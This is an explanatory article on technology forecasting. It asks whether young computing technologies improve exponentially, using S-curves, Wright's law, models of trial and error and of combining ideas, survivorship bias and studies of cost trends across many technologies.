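# Do early-stage computing technologies improve exponentially, and what counts as a technological plateau?

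## What it means to improve exponentially, to be at an early stage, and to plateau

Technology forecasting is the practice of estimating how well, or how cheaply, a technology will perform in future from its past performance. The usual method is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster fits a line or curve to past measurements and extends it. Forecasters have not settled on which curve to use. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that had tested their extrapolations against held-back data, and counted 16 uses of curves that level off at a ceiling and nine of curves that grow by a constant percentage indefinitely.

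Deciding whether to extrapolate a trend is hardest for a young technology, because its record is short. A new kind of processor, for example, may have only a few years of fast gains. Forecasts of artificial intelligence often assume that a young computing technology improves by a constant percentage each year until it reaches a plateau. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "improves", "young" and "plateau" mean.

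Young technologies do not all improve exponentially. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the late 1950s, nuclear power with a commercial plant in 1956 and solar cells on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958, so their age could not have predicted how differently their costs would change. Farmer and Lafond (2015) compared those costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of roughly 2,330. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States fluctuated widely but rose overall by a factor of two or three.

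### Shapes of improvement

A *performance metric* is a measured quantity whose change over time the forecaster counts as progress, such as operations per second per dollar. The *growth rate* is the proportional change in that metric per unit of time. If a processor improves from 10 units to 20 in one year and from 20 to 30 in the next, the absolute gain is the same in both years, but the growth rate falls from 100% to 50%.

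Improvement is *exponential* when a metric grows by the same percentage each year. Its *doubling time* is then also constant and equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where *g* is the annual growth rate. A metric that grows 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years, and one that grows 41% a year doubles in about two years. A cost that improves exponentially has a constant halving time instead.

The values in this table are invented. All four paths start at 10 and double in the first year.

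| Year | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 44 | 38 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 106 | 66 |
| 4 | 50 | 160 | 275 | 102 |
| 5 | 60 | 320 | 769 | 138 |
| 6 | 70 | 640 | 2,306 | 165 |

The linear path adds 10 every year. The exponential path doubles every year, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot (one where equal vertical distances represent equal multiples). On the *superexponential* path, the growth rate rises, here from 100% in the first year to 200% in the sixth, so the line bends upward on the same plot.

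The last column shows an *S-curve*, a path that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. It uses the most common formula, the logistic curve, in which performance at time *t* equals *L* / (1 + *a*e^(−*bt*)). *L* is the ceiling, here 200, while *a* and *b* set the curve's position and steepness. Absolute gains grow until the *inflection point*, at about year four, when the metric reaches half the ceiling, and shrink after that. The inflection point differs in other S-curves, such as the Gompertz curve, also common in forecasting, where it comes at about 37% of the ceiling. The logistic curve's growth rate falls from the very start, from 100% to 90% to 74%, while the absolute gains are still increasing, so whether the technology is speeding up in those years depends on which of the two is measured.

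In year two the exponential path is at 40 and the S-shaped path is at 38, a gap that a 5% measurement error would hide. A forecaster at that point may not be able to tell which path a technology is on, even though the two differ almost fourfold by year six.

Measured rates of improvement rarely stay constant for long. In the best-known example of exponential improvement, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on the most advanced chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the doubling time then lengthened to 18 months and later to two years. Growth was close to exponential within each period but not, strictly speaking, over the whole record. Whether one calls the whole record exponential depends on how long a period one considers and how much change in the rate one accepts.

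*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) states two hypotheses about how technologies improve that recur throughout the literature. Under the *generalised Moore's law*, a technology's performance or cost improves exponentially with time. Under *Wright's law*, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, unit cost falls as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. With a power of −0.32, for example, each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by about a fifth.

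The two laws can agree in practice, since production often grows exponentially too, but they attribute progress to different causes. Under the generalised Moore's law, as Nagy and colleagues put it, progress is inexorable and depends on time. Under Wright's law, progress depends on production, so a technology should not get cheaper at all before anyone manufactures it, and many young technologies are at that stage.

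### Three meanings of "early"

The simplest meaning of "early stage" is a small number of years since invention, but even this requires deciding when the stage starts and ends. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, dated the period in which a technology emerges and establishes itself in the market, for sixteen technologies from steam engines to mobile phones. The period could defensibly start with the first working prototype, the first commercial use, or the first product sold as a continuing series. It could end at points such as the year when 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology or the year of its steepest fall in cost. The average length was 22 years using one preferred start and end, and 75 years using the earliest start and latest end.

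"Early" can also mean *before commercial production*. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examines 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly while nobody was producing them commercially. Researchers made these improvements through new materials, process changes and smaller features. Wright's law doesn't easily explain these cases, because it relates falling costs to cumulative production. The cases also show why we need to distinguish the date of invention from the start of production. Inventors first used wind power to generate electricity in the 1890s, but Bento and Wilson date the start of continuous commercial production in Denmark to almost a century later.

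The remaining meaning is *distance from the ceiling*. A technology is at an early stage in this sense if its performance is still a small fraction of what it could ever be, even if it is mature by age and sales. Nearly all present-day processors use a type of circuit called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), which has been in mass production for decades. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the least energy that a processor must spend on switching its transistors, on charging the wires between them and on leakage. They estimated a ceiling of about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, some 200 times the efficiency of 2023 processors. CMOS is therefore still at an early stage by this measure, at about 0.5% of its maximum efficiency.

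A two-hundredfold improvement takes between seven and eight doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, CMOS would need about twenty years to improve that much.

The same record suggests that a technology's growth can slow while it is still "early" in this sense. Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that the energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and every 2.7 years since. On a logistic curve, a technology at 0.5% of its ceiling should still be growing at 99.5% of its initial rate. If the estimated ceiling is even roughly right, something other than nearness to it explains the slowdown. The estimate was meant to be accurate to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out "reversible" circuits, which would recover energy instead of shedding it as heat.

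Distance from the ceiling has two further defects as a definition. First, people seldom know the ceiling in advance, although CMOS is an exception because physics sets a bound. Two of Bento and Wilson's markers for the end of the formative phase rely on the year when a technology reached 10% of its eventual maximum, which nobody can identify until that maximum is apparent. Second, it is often unclear which ceiling is meant. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the computer industry's decades of roughly exponential growth as many overlapping S-curves, each belonging to a different innovation. A component may be close to its limit while the line of technologies it belongs to is still far from its own.

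The other defect is circularity. A logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost exactly an exponential. So if "early" means "far below the ceiling", and technologies follow logistic curves, then early-stage technologies improve exponentially more or less by definition. The claim is worth testing only if "early" refers to a period that one can date without knowing how the technology later develops.

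### What the metric does to the curve

A metric with a maximum cannot grow exponentially for long, however much the technology improves. Suppose a system answers 5% of the questions on a test correctly and doubles its score every year. After four years it scores 80% and cannot double its score again. Its score will level off as it approaches 100%, and the resulting S-curve may reflect only how the test is scored.

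The same progress can look like a plateau on one measure and exponential improvement on another. Suppose a system's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% to 97.5%. The gains are shrinking, so an observer could reasonably say that the system is approaching a plateau. But its error rate has halved steadily, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which is exponential improvement.

Taking a logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth, as computer chess shows. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) traced chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that they gained an average of 37.6 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. They correctly conclude that steady progress, measured in Elo, needs ever larger machines. But Elo is itself a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of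 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Converted into odds against a fixed opponent, a gain of 37.6 points a year is growth of about 24% a year, which doubles the odds in a little over three years. The same improvement is therefore linear when measured in rating points and exponential when measured in odds, and both descriptions are correct.

The conversion does not work in every case. Thompson and colleagues found that for programs that predict how proteins fold, which are usually scored from 0 to 100, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 6.7 points. Changing the axis does not remove the limit for anyone using that score, because a predicted structure cannot be better than fully correct.

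A claim that a technology improves exponentially is incomplete until it names a metric and a scale. Nagy and colleagues note that no single number captures a technology's performance: a computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price. They chose the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because it allows comparison across very different products, but acknowledged that the unit itself may change. A transistor on a modern chip, for example, is very different from an early one. Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with television sets, which improved greatly in quality while the data recorded only their cost. A claim of exponential improvement is more interesting when the metric is something people spend, such as energy or money, than when it is a score somebody devised.

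The same goes for statements that a technology has stopped improving, which also require a choice between two definitions of a plateau. A *rate-based plateau* is a period in which a metric improves more slowly than a stated rate. An *advance-based plateau* is a period without new fundamental ideas, whether or not the metric improves.

### Survivorship bias

The technologies that people remember, and that researchers have data on, are mostly those that kept improving. A device that improved quickly in a laboratory for three years and then stopped improving leaves a few papers and no price series. Judging the prospects of young technologies from the histories of famous ones is therefore an example of *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members that lasted.

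The main datasets all have some selection bias, usually for good reasons. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, which excluded any technology that its makers abandoned after five years. All sixteen of Bento and Wilson's technologies had reached the mass market. Funk and Magee chose their 13 cases because significant improvement had occurred, so their work can show that technologies sometimes improve quickly before production, but not how often they do.

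Farmer and Lafond report that they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, because they wanted to forecast technologies that do improve. Many of the 13 were old commodities such as crude oil, maize and cane sugar, which nobody expected to follow Moore's law. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate the failure rate among new technologies, which could well be higher than one in five. The other 53 can show how fast technologies improve, given that they improve.

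A forecaster with a few good years of data has also selected the technology for its fast gains, perhaps without noticing, because those gains drew attention to it rather than to slower technologies of the same period. Some of the gains will have been luck, so a trend line fitted to them will tend to be too steep, even if the underlying path is exponential.

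## Theoretical reasons for and against an exponential start

The surviving records over-represent technologies that kept improving, but any theory of how people improve a technology implies something about its first years, even if the technology later failed and left no data. The main theories imply different patterns for those years, largely because they are based on different assumptions about effort.

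### The argument for a slow start

The best-known argument for a slow start comes from Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant who popularised the technology S-curve in 1986. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) set out his reasoning in *Choosing Technology*. At first, researchers spend most of their effort on experiments, many of which fail, so performance barely improves. The failures rule out unworkable approaches, and eventually firms can stop searching and exploit what they have learned. Each unit of effort then produces a much larger gain. Gains shrink again as the technology approaches its physical or design limits.

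The levelling off is easier to document than the slow start. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe attempts to make phthalic anhydride, an ingredient of plastics, more efficiently from naphthalene. Scientists at several companies spent about 100 person-years on the problem between 1940 and 1958, and performance improved steadily. They spent another 70 person-years between 1958 and 1972 and achieved little. Effort per year hardly changed, so this is good evidence of diminishing returns. The example doesn't show a slow start, though, because performance was already rising steadily at the beginning of the period.

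Foster's curve plots performance against effort, not time. If spending on a technology doubles every year, researchers may get through the flat early part of the curve in two or three years, whereas a handful of academics might take decades. Predicting how long a slow start will last therefore also requires a forecast of effort.

A slow start in Foster's sense may not conflict with exponential improvement. A metric that doubles from 1 to 2 to 4 looks flat on a linear plot that runs up to 1,000, even though its growth rate is constant. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is highest at the flat-looking beginning. Foster's argument contradicts an exponential start only if early effort also produces smaller percentage gains than later effort. The story about failed experiments suggests this, since a failed experiment improves performance by 0%. In that case the growth rate would begin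 near zero and rise, and early improvement would be superexponential.

Gans and colleagues object to treating the curve as a fact about the technology. Its usual explanation depends on firms choosing to explore first and exploit later, and they could choose otherwise. In their model, a start-up faces many possible logistic curves and picks one by deciding how long to explore. To keep the mathematics simple, they make each curve infinitely steep, so that performance is zero until exploration ends and then jumps straight to its ceiling. They also assume that longer exploration buys a higher ceiling. The start-up chooses the exploration time *T* that maximises

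Π(*T*) / (1 + δ)^*T* − *c*(*T*),

where Π(*T*) is the profit from the finished product, δ is the rate at which the firm discounts future profit, and *c*(*T*) is the cost of exploring. An impatient firm, or one short of money, picks a smaller *T* and ends up with a lower ceiling.

The flat start in this model is an assumption, so the model is not evidence that young technologies improve slowly. The model does add a possible trade-off between early and late progress, which Gans and colleagues illustrate with two electric car companies that both relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place quickly built a business around swapping existing batteries, sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla began with an expensive sports car while continuing to develop its batteries, and reached the mass market by 2018. But they also give a case where the quicker route won. In the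 1970s race to make human insulin with the new tools of biotechnology, Genentech built the necessary DNA from commercially available materials and beat Biogen, which had taken a more ambitious scientific approach.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that incentives affect how much people explore. Gans and colleagues cite an experiment by Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso in which participants ran a simulated lemonade stand. Among participants paid according to their profits throughout, 40% found the best location, compared with 80% of those paid only for profits in the second half. Running a lemonade stand is very different from developing a new kind of processor, but the result fits the idea that pressure for early results can reduce later performance.

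It is less clear that a whole industry would show the same flat start. Gans and colleagues list three conditions for this: firms must see the same opportunity, be free to pursue it, and learn from each other's failures. The result also depends on what forecasters measure. They usually track the best product available, so one firm that stops exploring early can raise the industry's measured performance. If they measure laboratory devices instead, they may find improvement in years when nothing is on sale, as in the 13 technologies that Funk and Magee studied.

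### Improvement by trial and error

Foster's argument does not specify how quickly learning pays off. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derive an answer from a simple model of trial and error. They describe a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also affects others, as when a larger battery requires a stronger frame. The number of components affected by each change, including the one changed, is *d*, which measures the complexity of the design. Each attempt at innovation has four steps:

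1. Pick a component at random.
2. Identify the other components that depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in this group.
4. Keep the changes if the group's total cost has fallen, and otherwise discard them all.

Suppose first that there is one component, whose cost can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Half of all attempts improve it when its cost is 0.5, but only one in ten does when its cost is 0.1. A successful attempt halves the cost on average, so improvements stay the same size in percentage terms but become rarer. The expected cost after *t* attempts is 1/(1 + *t*). It reaches a half after one attempt, a quarter after three and an eighth after seven, so each halving takes twice as many attempts as the last.

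Complexity makes progress slower still, because several new costs must turn out well together. In the general case the cost after *t* attempts is approximately

*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) × (1 + *t*/*t*₀)^(−1/(γ*d*)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component and *t*₀ is the length of an initial phase. After that phase, cost falls as a power of the number of attempts. If γ*d* is 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. If γ*d* is 3, each doubling cuts it by about a fifth, which is typical of the figures that researchers report for Wright's law.

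The model counts attempts rather than years, so this is not exponential improvement over time. Its prediction for the first years depends on how many attempts people make. If they make the same number every year, the percentage rate at which cost falls is highest at the start and has halved after *t*₀ attempts. The path is close to exponential only well before then. When γ*d* is 3, cost has fallen by only a fifth by the end of the initial phase, so an observer would have little chance of seeing an exponential trend.

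If the cumulative number of attempts grows by 20% a year and γ*d* is still 3, cost eventually falls at a constant rate of about 6% a year. But if the technology starts with only a tenth of *t*₀ attempts already made, cost falls at first by only about 0.5% a year. The rate reaches 3% after about 13 years and 5.4% after 25. This is Foster's slow start, followed by an exponential. The same mechanism can therefore produce a fast start that slows down if effort is constant, or a slow start that speeds up if effort is growing. McNerney and colleagues also found that *t*₀ is longer for designs with more components, so when effort is growing, a complicated technology should take longer to reach its steady rate.

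Progress need not be smooth. In some simulations by McNerney and colleagues, one component was much harder to improve than the rest. As the others got cheaper, it came to account for most of the total cost, which then fell in rare, large steps. Between steps the technology seemed to have stopped improving, although the model's only limit on improvement is a cost of zero. A flat stretch of a few years in a real technology could likewise come from a single component that is hard to improve.

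Real engineers do better than chance because they build on the current design and use scientific knowledge, whereas the model draws each new cost independently of earlier ones. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could change the model's predictions. The model also keeps the connections between components fixed, which is a strong assumption for a young technology because its basic design is often still changing.

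### When Wright's law becomes exponential

Comparing the trial-and-error model with data requires an observable stand-in for the number of attempts. The most common choice is cumulative production, which turns the model's power law into Wright's law. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law coincide if production grows exponentially.

The derivation takes two lines. Let *C* be unit cost and *Y* cumulative production. Wright's law states that

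*C* = *A* × *Y*^(−*w*),

where *A* is a constant and *w* is the strength of the learning effect. If cumulative production grows exponentially, then *Y* = *Y*₀e^(*gt*), and substituting this into Wright's law gives

*C* = *A* × *Y*₀^(−*w*) × e^(−*wgt*).

Everything before the last term is constant, so cost falls exponentially at the rate *wg*. Conversely, if cost falls exponentially at a rate *m* while cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, then cost is a power of cumulative production with *w* = *m*/*g*. With *w* at 0.32 and cumulative production growing by 25% a year, cost falls by about 7% a year under either law, so cost data alone are not enough to distinguish the two laws.

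The equivalence can fail at the start of production, even if annual output grows by exactly 25% a year from the first year. Cumulative production begins at zero, so it grows much faster than output at first. This table shows what Wright's law predicts when *w* is 0.32.

| Year | Output | Cumulative production | Growth in cumulative production | Fall in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
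| 2 | 125 | 225 | 125% | 23% |
| 3 | 156 | 381 | 69% | 16% |
| 4 | 195 | 577 | 51% | 12% |
| 5 | 244 | 821 | 42% | 11% |
| 10 | 745 | 3,325 | 29% | 8% |

Costs fall three times as fast in the second year as they eventually will, so anyone who fitted an exponential to the first five years would badly overestimate later progress. Foster's argument suggests the opposite pattern. The difference arises because Wright's law has no equivalent of the initial phase in the trial-and-error model, and under it the second unit ever made counts as a full doubling of experience.

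Actual output is rarely so regular in the early years. A firm may build three prototypes, nothing for two years and then a batch of fifty, so its cumulative production isn't growing exponentially in any useful sense. Wright's law may also not describe how young technologies improve. As Basnet and Magee note in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright studied how aircraft makers got better at manufacturing fixed designs. A young technology usually improves because people change the design.

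### Improvement by combining ideas

Basnet and Magee wanted to explain why performance so often improves exponentially across a series of new designs. They assume that inventors make new ideas by combining old ones. The Wright brothers, for example, worked out how to control an aeroplane partly by comparing it to a bicycle, which the rider must continually balance. Each successful combination becomes an ingredient for others, so the stock of ideas can grow like money earning compound interest.

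In their simulation, each idea takes part in one attempted combination per time step on average. A pool of *N* ideas therefore yields *N*/2 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the pool after one step is

*N* × (1 + *p*/2).

With *p* at 0.25, the pool grows by 12.5% per step from the beginning, doubling about every six steps.

Two properties of a technology then determine how much it gains from the growing pool. One is complexity, which Basnet and Magee take from the trial-and-error model: the more components each change affects, the fewer new ideas will fit. The other is how strongly performance responds to a change in the design. Shrinking the features on a chip raises its computing speed per unit of volume by the cube of the reduction. Enlarging a blast furnace raises its capacity per dollar only in proportion to its linear size. If *K* is the growth rate of the pool,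 *d* the complexity and *S* the exponent that relates performance to size (3 for the chip and 1 for the furnace), the technology improves at the rate

*SK*/*d*.

All three are constants, so improvement is exponential. If chips and blast furnaces were equally complex, chips would improve three times as fast while drawing on the same ideas.

As in the trial-and-error model, exponential growth depends on an assumption about effort. The model assumes that every idea is used in an attempt at every step, so the number of attempts grows in proportion to the pool of ideas. Basnet and Magee call this assumption critical and say growth would choke off without it. If inventors could make only a fixed number of attempts each year, the pool would grow by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. They support the assumption with the roughly exponential growth of patents and research spending. That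 is reasonable evidence for the economy as a whole over the past century or so, but much weaker evidence about a particular technology in its first decade.

Basnet and Magee get a constant rate of improvement by dropping a term that matters only when there are few ideas, as in a technology's early years. In the trial-and-error model, this term produces the initial phase, which lasts longer for designs with many components. Their formula therefore gives the long-run rate, and a complicated technology could start more slowly than the formula predicts.

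Basnet and Magee also test what happens if ideas can run out. In their basic simulation, inventors can reuse an idea endlessly, for example by combining *a* with *b* and then adding *a* again. In another version, each basic idea can appear only once in any combination, so *n* basic ideas allow at most 2^*n* − 1 possible ideas, which is 31 for five basic ideas, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. The pool of ideas in this version follows an S-curve. If it grew by 12.5% per step without slowing down, it would exhaust the possibilities from five basic ideas in about 15 steps and those from twenty in about 92.

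In a fuller version, science supplies new basic ideas as understanding grows. A pool that started with twenty basic ideas grew at close to its theoretical rate of 0.118 per step, whether new ones arrived quickly or slowly. With five, it grew that fast only if new ones arrived quickly. When scientific understanding had to grow fivefold before each new basic idea, the pool repeatedly stagnated and grew by an average of 0.039 per step.

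Basnet and Magee compare this halting growth to the centuries of slow technical progress before the late eighteenth century. In their model, however, all technologies share one pool of ideas. A technology invented today could draw on everything engineers already know, so being new would hardly affect how fast it improves. In Foster's argument, by contrast, developers must learn most of what they need by working on the new technology itself. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the technology. A new chip design can reuse decades of work on materials and manufacturing, but a device that relies on an unfamiliar physical effect may have few relevant ideas to build on and could behave more like the simulation that started with five ideas.

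### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

An observer who saw only the beginning of the S-curve in the simulation with limited ideas would not know that a limit existed. The logistic curve shows how long this ignorance can last. On that curve, performance is

*P* = *L* / (1 + *a*e^(−*bt*)),

with *L* again the ceiling. Early on, *a*e^(−*bt*) is much greater than 1, so one can ignore the 1 and obtain

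*E* = (*L*/*a*)e^(*bt*).

This is the exponential that matches the start of the curve. Dividing it by actual performance shows how far it overshoots:

*E*/*P* = 1 + e^(*bt*)/*a*.

The distance still to go, *L* − *P*, equals *P* × *a*e^(−*bt*). The ratio *x* = *P*/(*L* − *P*) is therefore e^(*bt*)/*a*, and the exponential overshoots *P* by a factor of 1 + *x*.

| Performance as a share of the ceiling | Overshoot of the matching exponential |
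|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% |

If measurements scatter by a factor of 1.5, the gap does not become as large as the scatter until the technology reaches a third of its ceiling, where *x* is 0.5. The inflection point, where *x* is 1, comes one initial doubling time later, because *x* doubles in each such period. A technology that started out doubling every two years would therefore reach its inflection point only two years after the gap became as large as the scatter.

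Many measurements would help, since averaging them reduces the scatter. But the calculation also understates how hard the bend is to detect, because it assumes that the matching exponential is known. In practice, forecasters have to fit it to the same data, and the fitted line will tilt to follow any early bend, making the gap look smaller. If overall progress is the product of several S-curves that take off at different times, the bend may come later still.

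More data from the early period would not determine the ceiling, *L*, because the matching exponential contains *L* and *a* only as a ratio, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged. For example, one technology might have a ceiling of 200 and *a* at 20, and another a ceiling of 2,000 and *a* at 200, with *b* set so that both initially double about once a year. After two years they have reached 33 and 39, but after ten years they have reached 196 and 1,673. Early data can therefore be enough to estimate the growth rate quite well while leaving the ceiling uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

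The ceiling becomes easier to estimate later on. The blog post *s curves theodore modis* (2024), which contains notes on a book by the forecaster Theodore Modis, reports that data covering about half of a growth process, with errors of no more than 10% per point, give an estimated ceiling within 20% of the true one in nine cases out of ten. On a logistic curve, the halfway point is the inflection point, and by then the technology is no longer young. This accuracy also depends on growth following an S-curve.

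That last condition matters because improvement can slow without a ceiling. In the trial-and-error model with constant effort, the percentage rate of improvement falls from the start, even though cost can keep falling towards zero forever. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to that record would find a ceiling that does not exist. Estimating a real ceiling early requires information from outside the performance record, such as the physical limits that Ho and colleagues used for CMOS processors.

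## Comparisons across many technologies

A few years of data cannot show where a technology will stop improving, so researchers have looked for patterns across many technologies. Those who studied costs mostly found steady exponential improvement, while those who tracked the best product on sale found long flat periods broken by jumps. Both groups studied computing hardware, so differences between computing and other technologies don't fully explain the disagreement.

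### Forecasting costs from past data

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and sources of energy. Three were the generalised Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year delay. The fourth relates cost only to current annual production, on the theory that all progress comes from economies of scale. The fifth relates cost to both cumulative and annual production, and the sixth to cumulative production and time.

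They tested the formulas by *hindcasting*, which means fitting each one to the data before a given year, using it to forecast costs in later years, and comparing those forecasts with the actual costs. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. They saw this as a sign of overfitting, which happens when a formula is flexible enough to match chance variation in the data. A close fit to a technology's first few years is therefore weak evidence that the technology will stay on the fitted curve.

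Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the generalised Moore's law close behind. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about three after twenty. The design of the test may explain part of Wright's law's lead, because its cost forecasts used known levels of cumulative production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. The two laws did about equally well because they coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially, as it roughly did in almost every case. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, urged forecasters to consider how time relates to measures of effort such as cumulative production.

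These errors are hard to judge without a benchmark such as a forecast of no change, which was not among the six formulas. If a technology's cost falls by 5% a year, a forecast of no change would be wrong by a factor of 1.7 after ten years, which is not much worse than the typical error. The comparison is rough, since the typical error also reflects faster and more erratic technologies. But it suggests that exponential forecasts add little for slow technologies over a few years.

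Farmer and Lafond modeled technology costs as a *random walk with drift* and objected to forecasting from a fixed trend line. If the cost of memory chips falls unusually far one year, their forecast starts from the new cost and continues at the average rate of decline, whereas a trend-line forecast returns to the old line. They found their method more accurate, especially over short periods. On this view, a technology has a characteristic average rate of improvement but does not return to a fixed exponential path after an unusually good or bad year.

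Their model also predicts how large the errors should be. Let *K* be the standard deviation of yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, *m* the number of past changes used to estimate the average rate, and *τ* the number of years ahead. If *K* is known and yearly changes are independent, the expected squared error in the logarithm is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, an error that recurs in every year of the forecast. When the rate is estimated from only five past changes, the second term exceeds the first after five years.

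The cost of memory chips fell by an average factor of about 90 per decade. For a technology that behaves like them, one standard deviation of error in a ten-year forecast would be a factor of eight if the forecast were based on only five yearly changes, and a factor of between four and five if it were based on sixteen. When Farmer and Lafond made over 6,000 forecasts of up to twenty years, the squared errors were about twice what the formula behind these estimates predicts. They attributed the excess to a tendency for good and bad years to come in runs.

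### Rates of improvement in computing and elsewhere

Nagy and colleagues argue that computing improves at a different rate from other technologies but along a path of the same shape. Farmer and Lafond's estimated rates differ greatly between technologies. The last column of this table gives *K*, and a larger value means costs changed more erratically from year to year.

| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | *K* |
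|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 0.24 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | 36% | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 30% | 0.29 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Polypropylene | 10 | 10% | 0.07 |
| Japanese beer | 18 | 3% | 0.05 |

Hard disks, transistors and memory chips halved in cost roughly every 14 to 19 months. Only DNA sequencing became cheaper faster, with costs falling 57% a year. Among the other technologies with significant improvement, only laser diodes fell in cost by more than about 12% a year.

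Technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more, which Farmer and Lafond say they had no reason to expect. But computing fluctuates less relative to how fast it improves. The cost of memory chips falls by 36% in an average year, and if yearly changes follow a normal distribution, it should rise in about one year in eight. The same calculation gives about one year in four for solar modules, because their average improvement is much smaller.

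Improvement rates have been reliably measured in just over 30 fields, which contain less than 15% of US patents, according to Singh, Triulzi and Magee's *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). They used patents to estimate rates for 1,757 fields. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 288.8% for a field of network management software, according to a summary by ITIF (2020), an American technology-policy think tank. More than 60% of the fields improve by less than 12.5% a year, so their performance takes about six years or longer to double.

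If these estimates are even roughly right, the rates associated with Moore's law are unusual. A forecaster who knows only that a technology is new should probably expect much slower improvement, though knowing that it is a computing technology would justify a higher guess. But a single rate for each field doesn't show whether the field improved faster or slower in its early years.

### Whether a technology keeps its rate

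An exponential forecast depends on a good estimate of the past rate of improvement and on that rate continuing. Farmer and Lafond found that their forecast errors shrank as they used more past data, up to sixteen yearly changes, beyond which fewer than a third of their technologies had long enough records. If rates often changed, forecasters would do better to use only the last few years of data. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast over long periods, but the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

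In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, Lienhard (1979) made the stronger claim that a technology's rate of improvement never changes once people are motivated to improve it, though newer technologies start with higher rates. He used fourteen examples, some covering centuries, and measured how many times better each technology became in thirty years, roughly an engineer's working life. Mechanical clocks and land transport improved about twofold, and steam power 2.5-fold. He thought engineers and their customers quickly settle on a percentage improvement they expect from a device, and seldom demand more.

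Lienhard's figures for clocks do not support such a strict rule. He defined accuracy as the number of days a clock could run before it was a second wrong. On a plot covering some six centuries, the improvement looks close to exponential, with a correlation of 0.97. The individual measurements are much less regular:

| Date | Days per second of error |
|---|---|
| about 1580 | 0.03 |
| 1715 | 2.5 |
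| 1758 | 9.8 |
| 1850 | 6.7 |
| 1877 | 40 |
| 1904 | 66.7 |

Clock accuracy doubled about every 22 years between 1580 and 1758, and then did not improve for almost a century. Lienhard treats the eighteenth-century clocks as a temporary rise above the long-run trend, which is reasonable for describing six hundred years of improvement. But an observer in 1850 could just as reasonably have concluded that clocks had stopped improving.

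His definitions also exclude some of the strongest counterexamples. His rule stops applying when a technology is "complete", meaning that physical limits prevent indefinite improvement, or "replaced", meaning that a new development has changed its basic character. Steam engines followed his exponential until about 1850 and then fell below it, so he classed them as complete. He may be right, but these exceptions make the rule less useful for forecasting, because engineers in 1850 could not easily have known that one was about to apply.

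Balloons are a more serious problem for applying the rule to young technologies. In 1783 the altitude record rose from 84 feet on 15 October to 9,000 feet on 1 December, more than a hundredfold in under seven weeks. It then rose little for well over a century, until fliers had breathing equipment. Lienhard describes the technology as physically limited during that period. A forecaster in December 1783 would have had rapid early growth to extrapolate and, apart from knowing that air thins with altitude, no evidence of the coming delay.

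Two of Lienhard's examples cover the early years of computing. Computer speed, measured by how fast a machine could add, doubled about every nine months between 1945 and 1970. The number of components on a chip doubled about every year from 1959 to 1976. He took both rates from other researchers' curves. Growth in chip density later slowed, contrary to his rule. Over longer periods, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that growth in computing has instead sped up, with doubling times that shrink.

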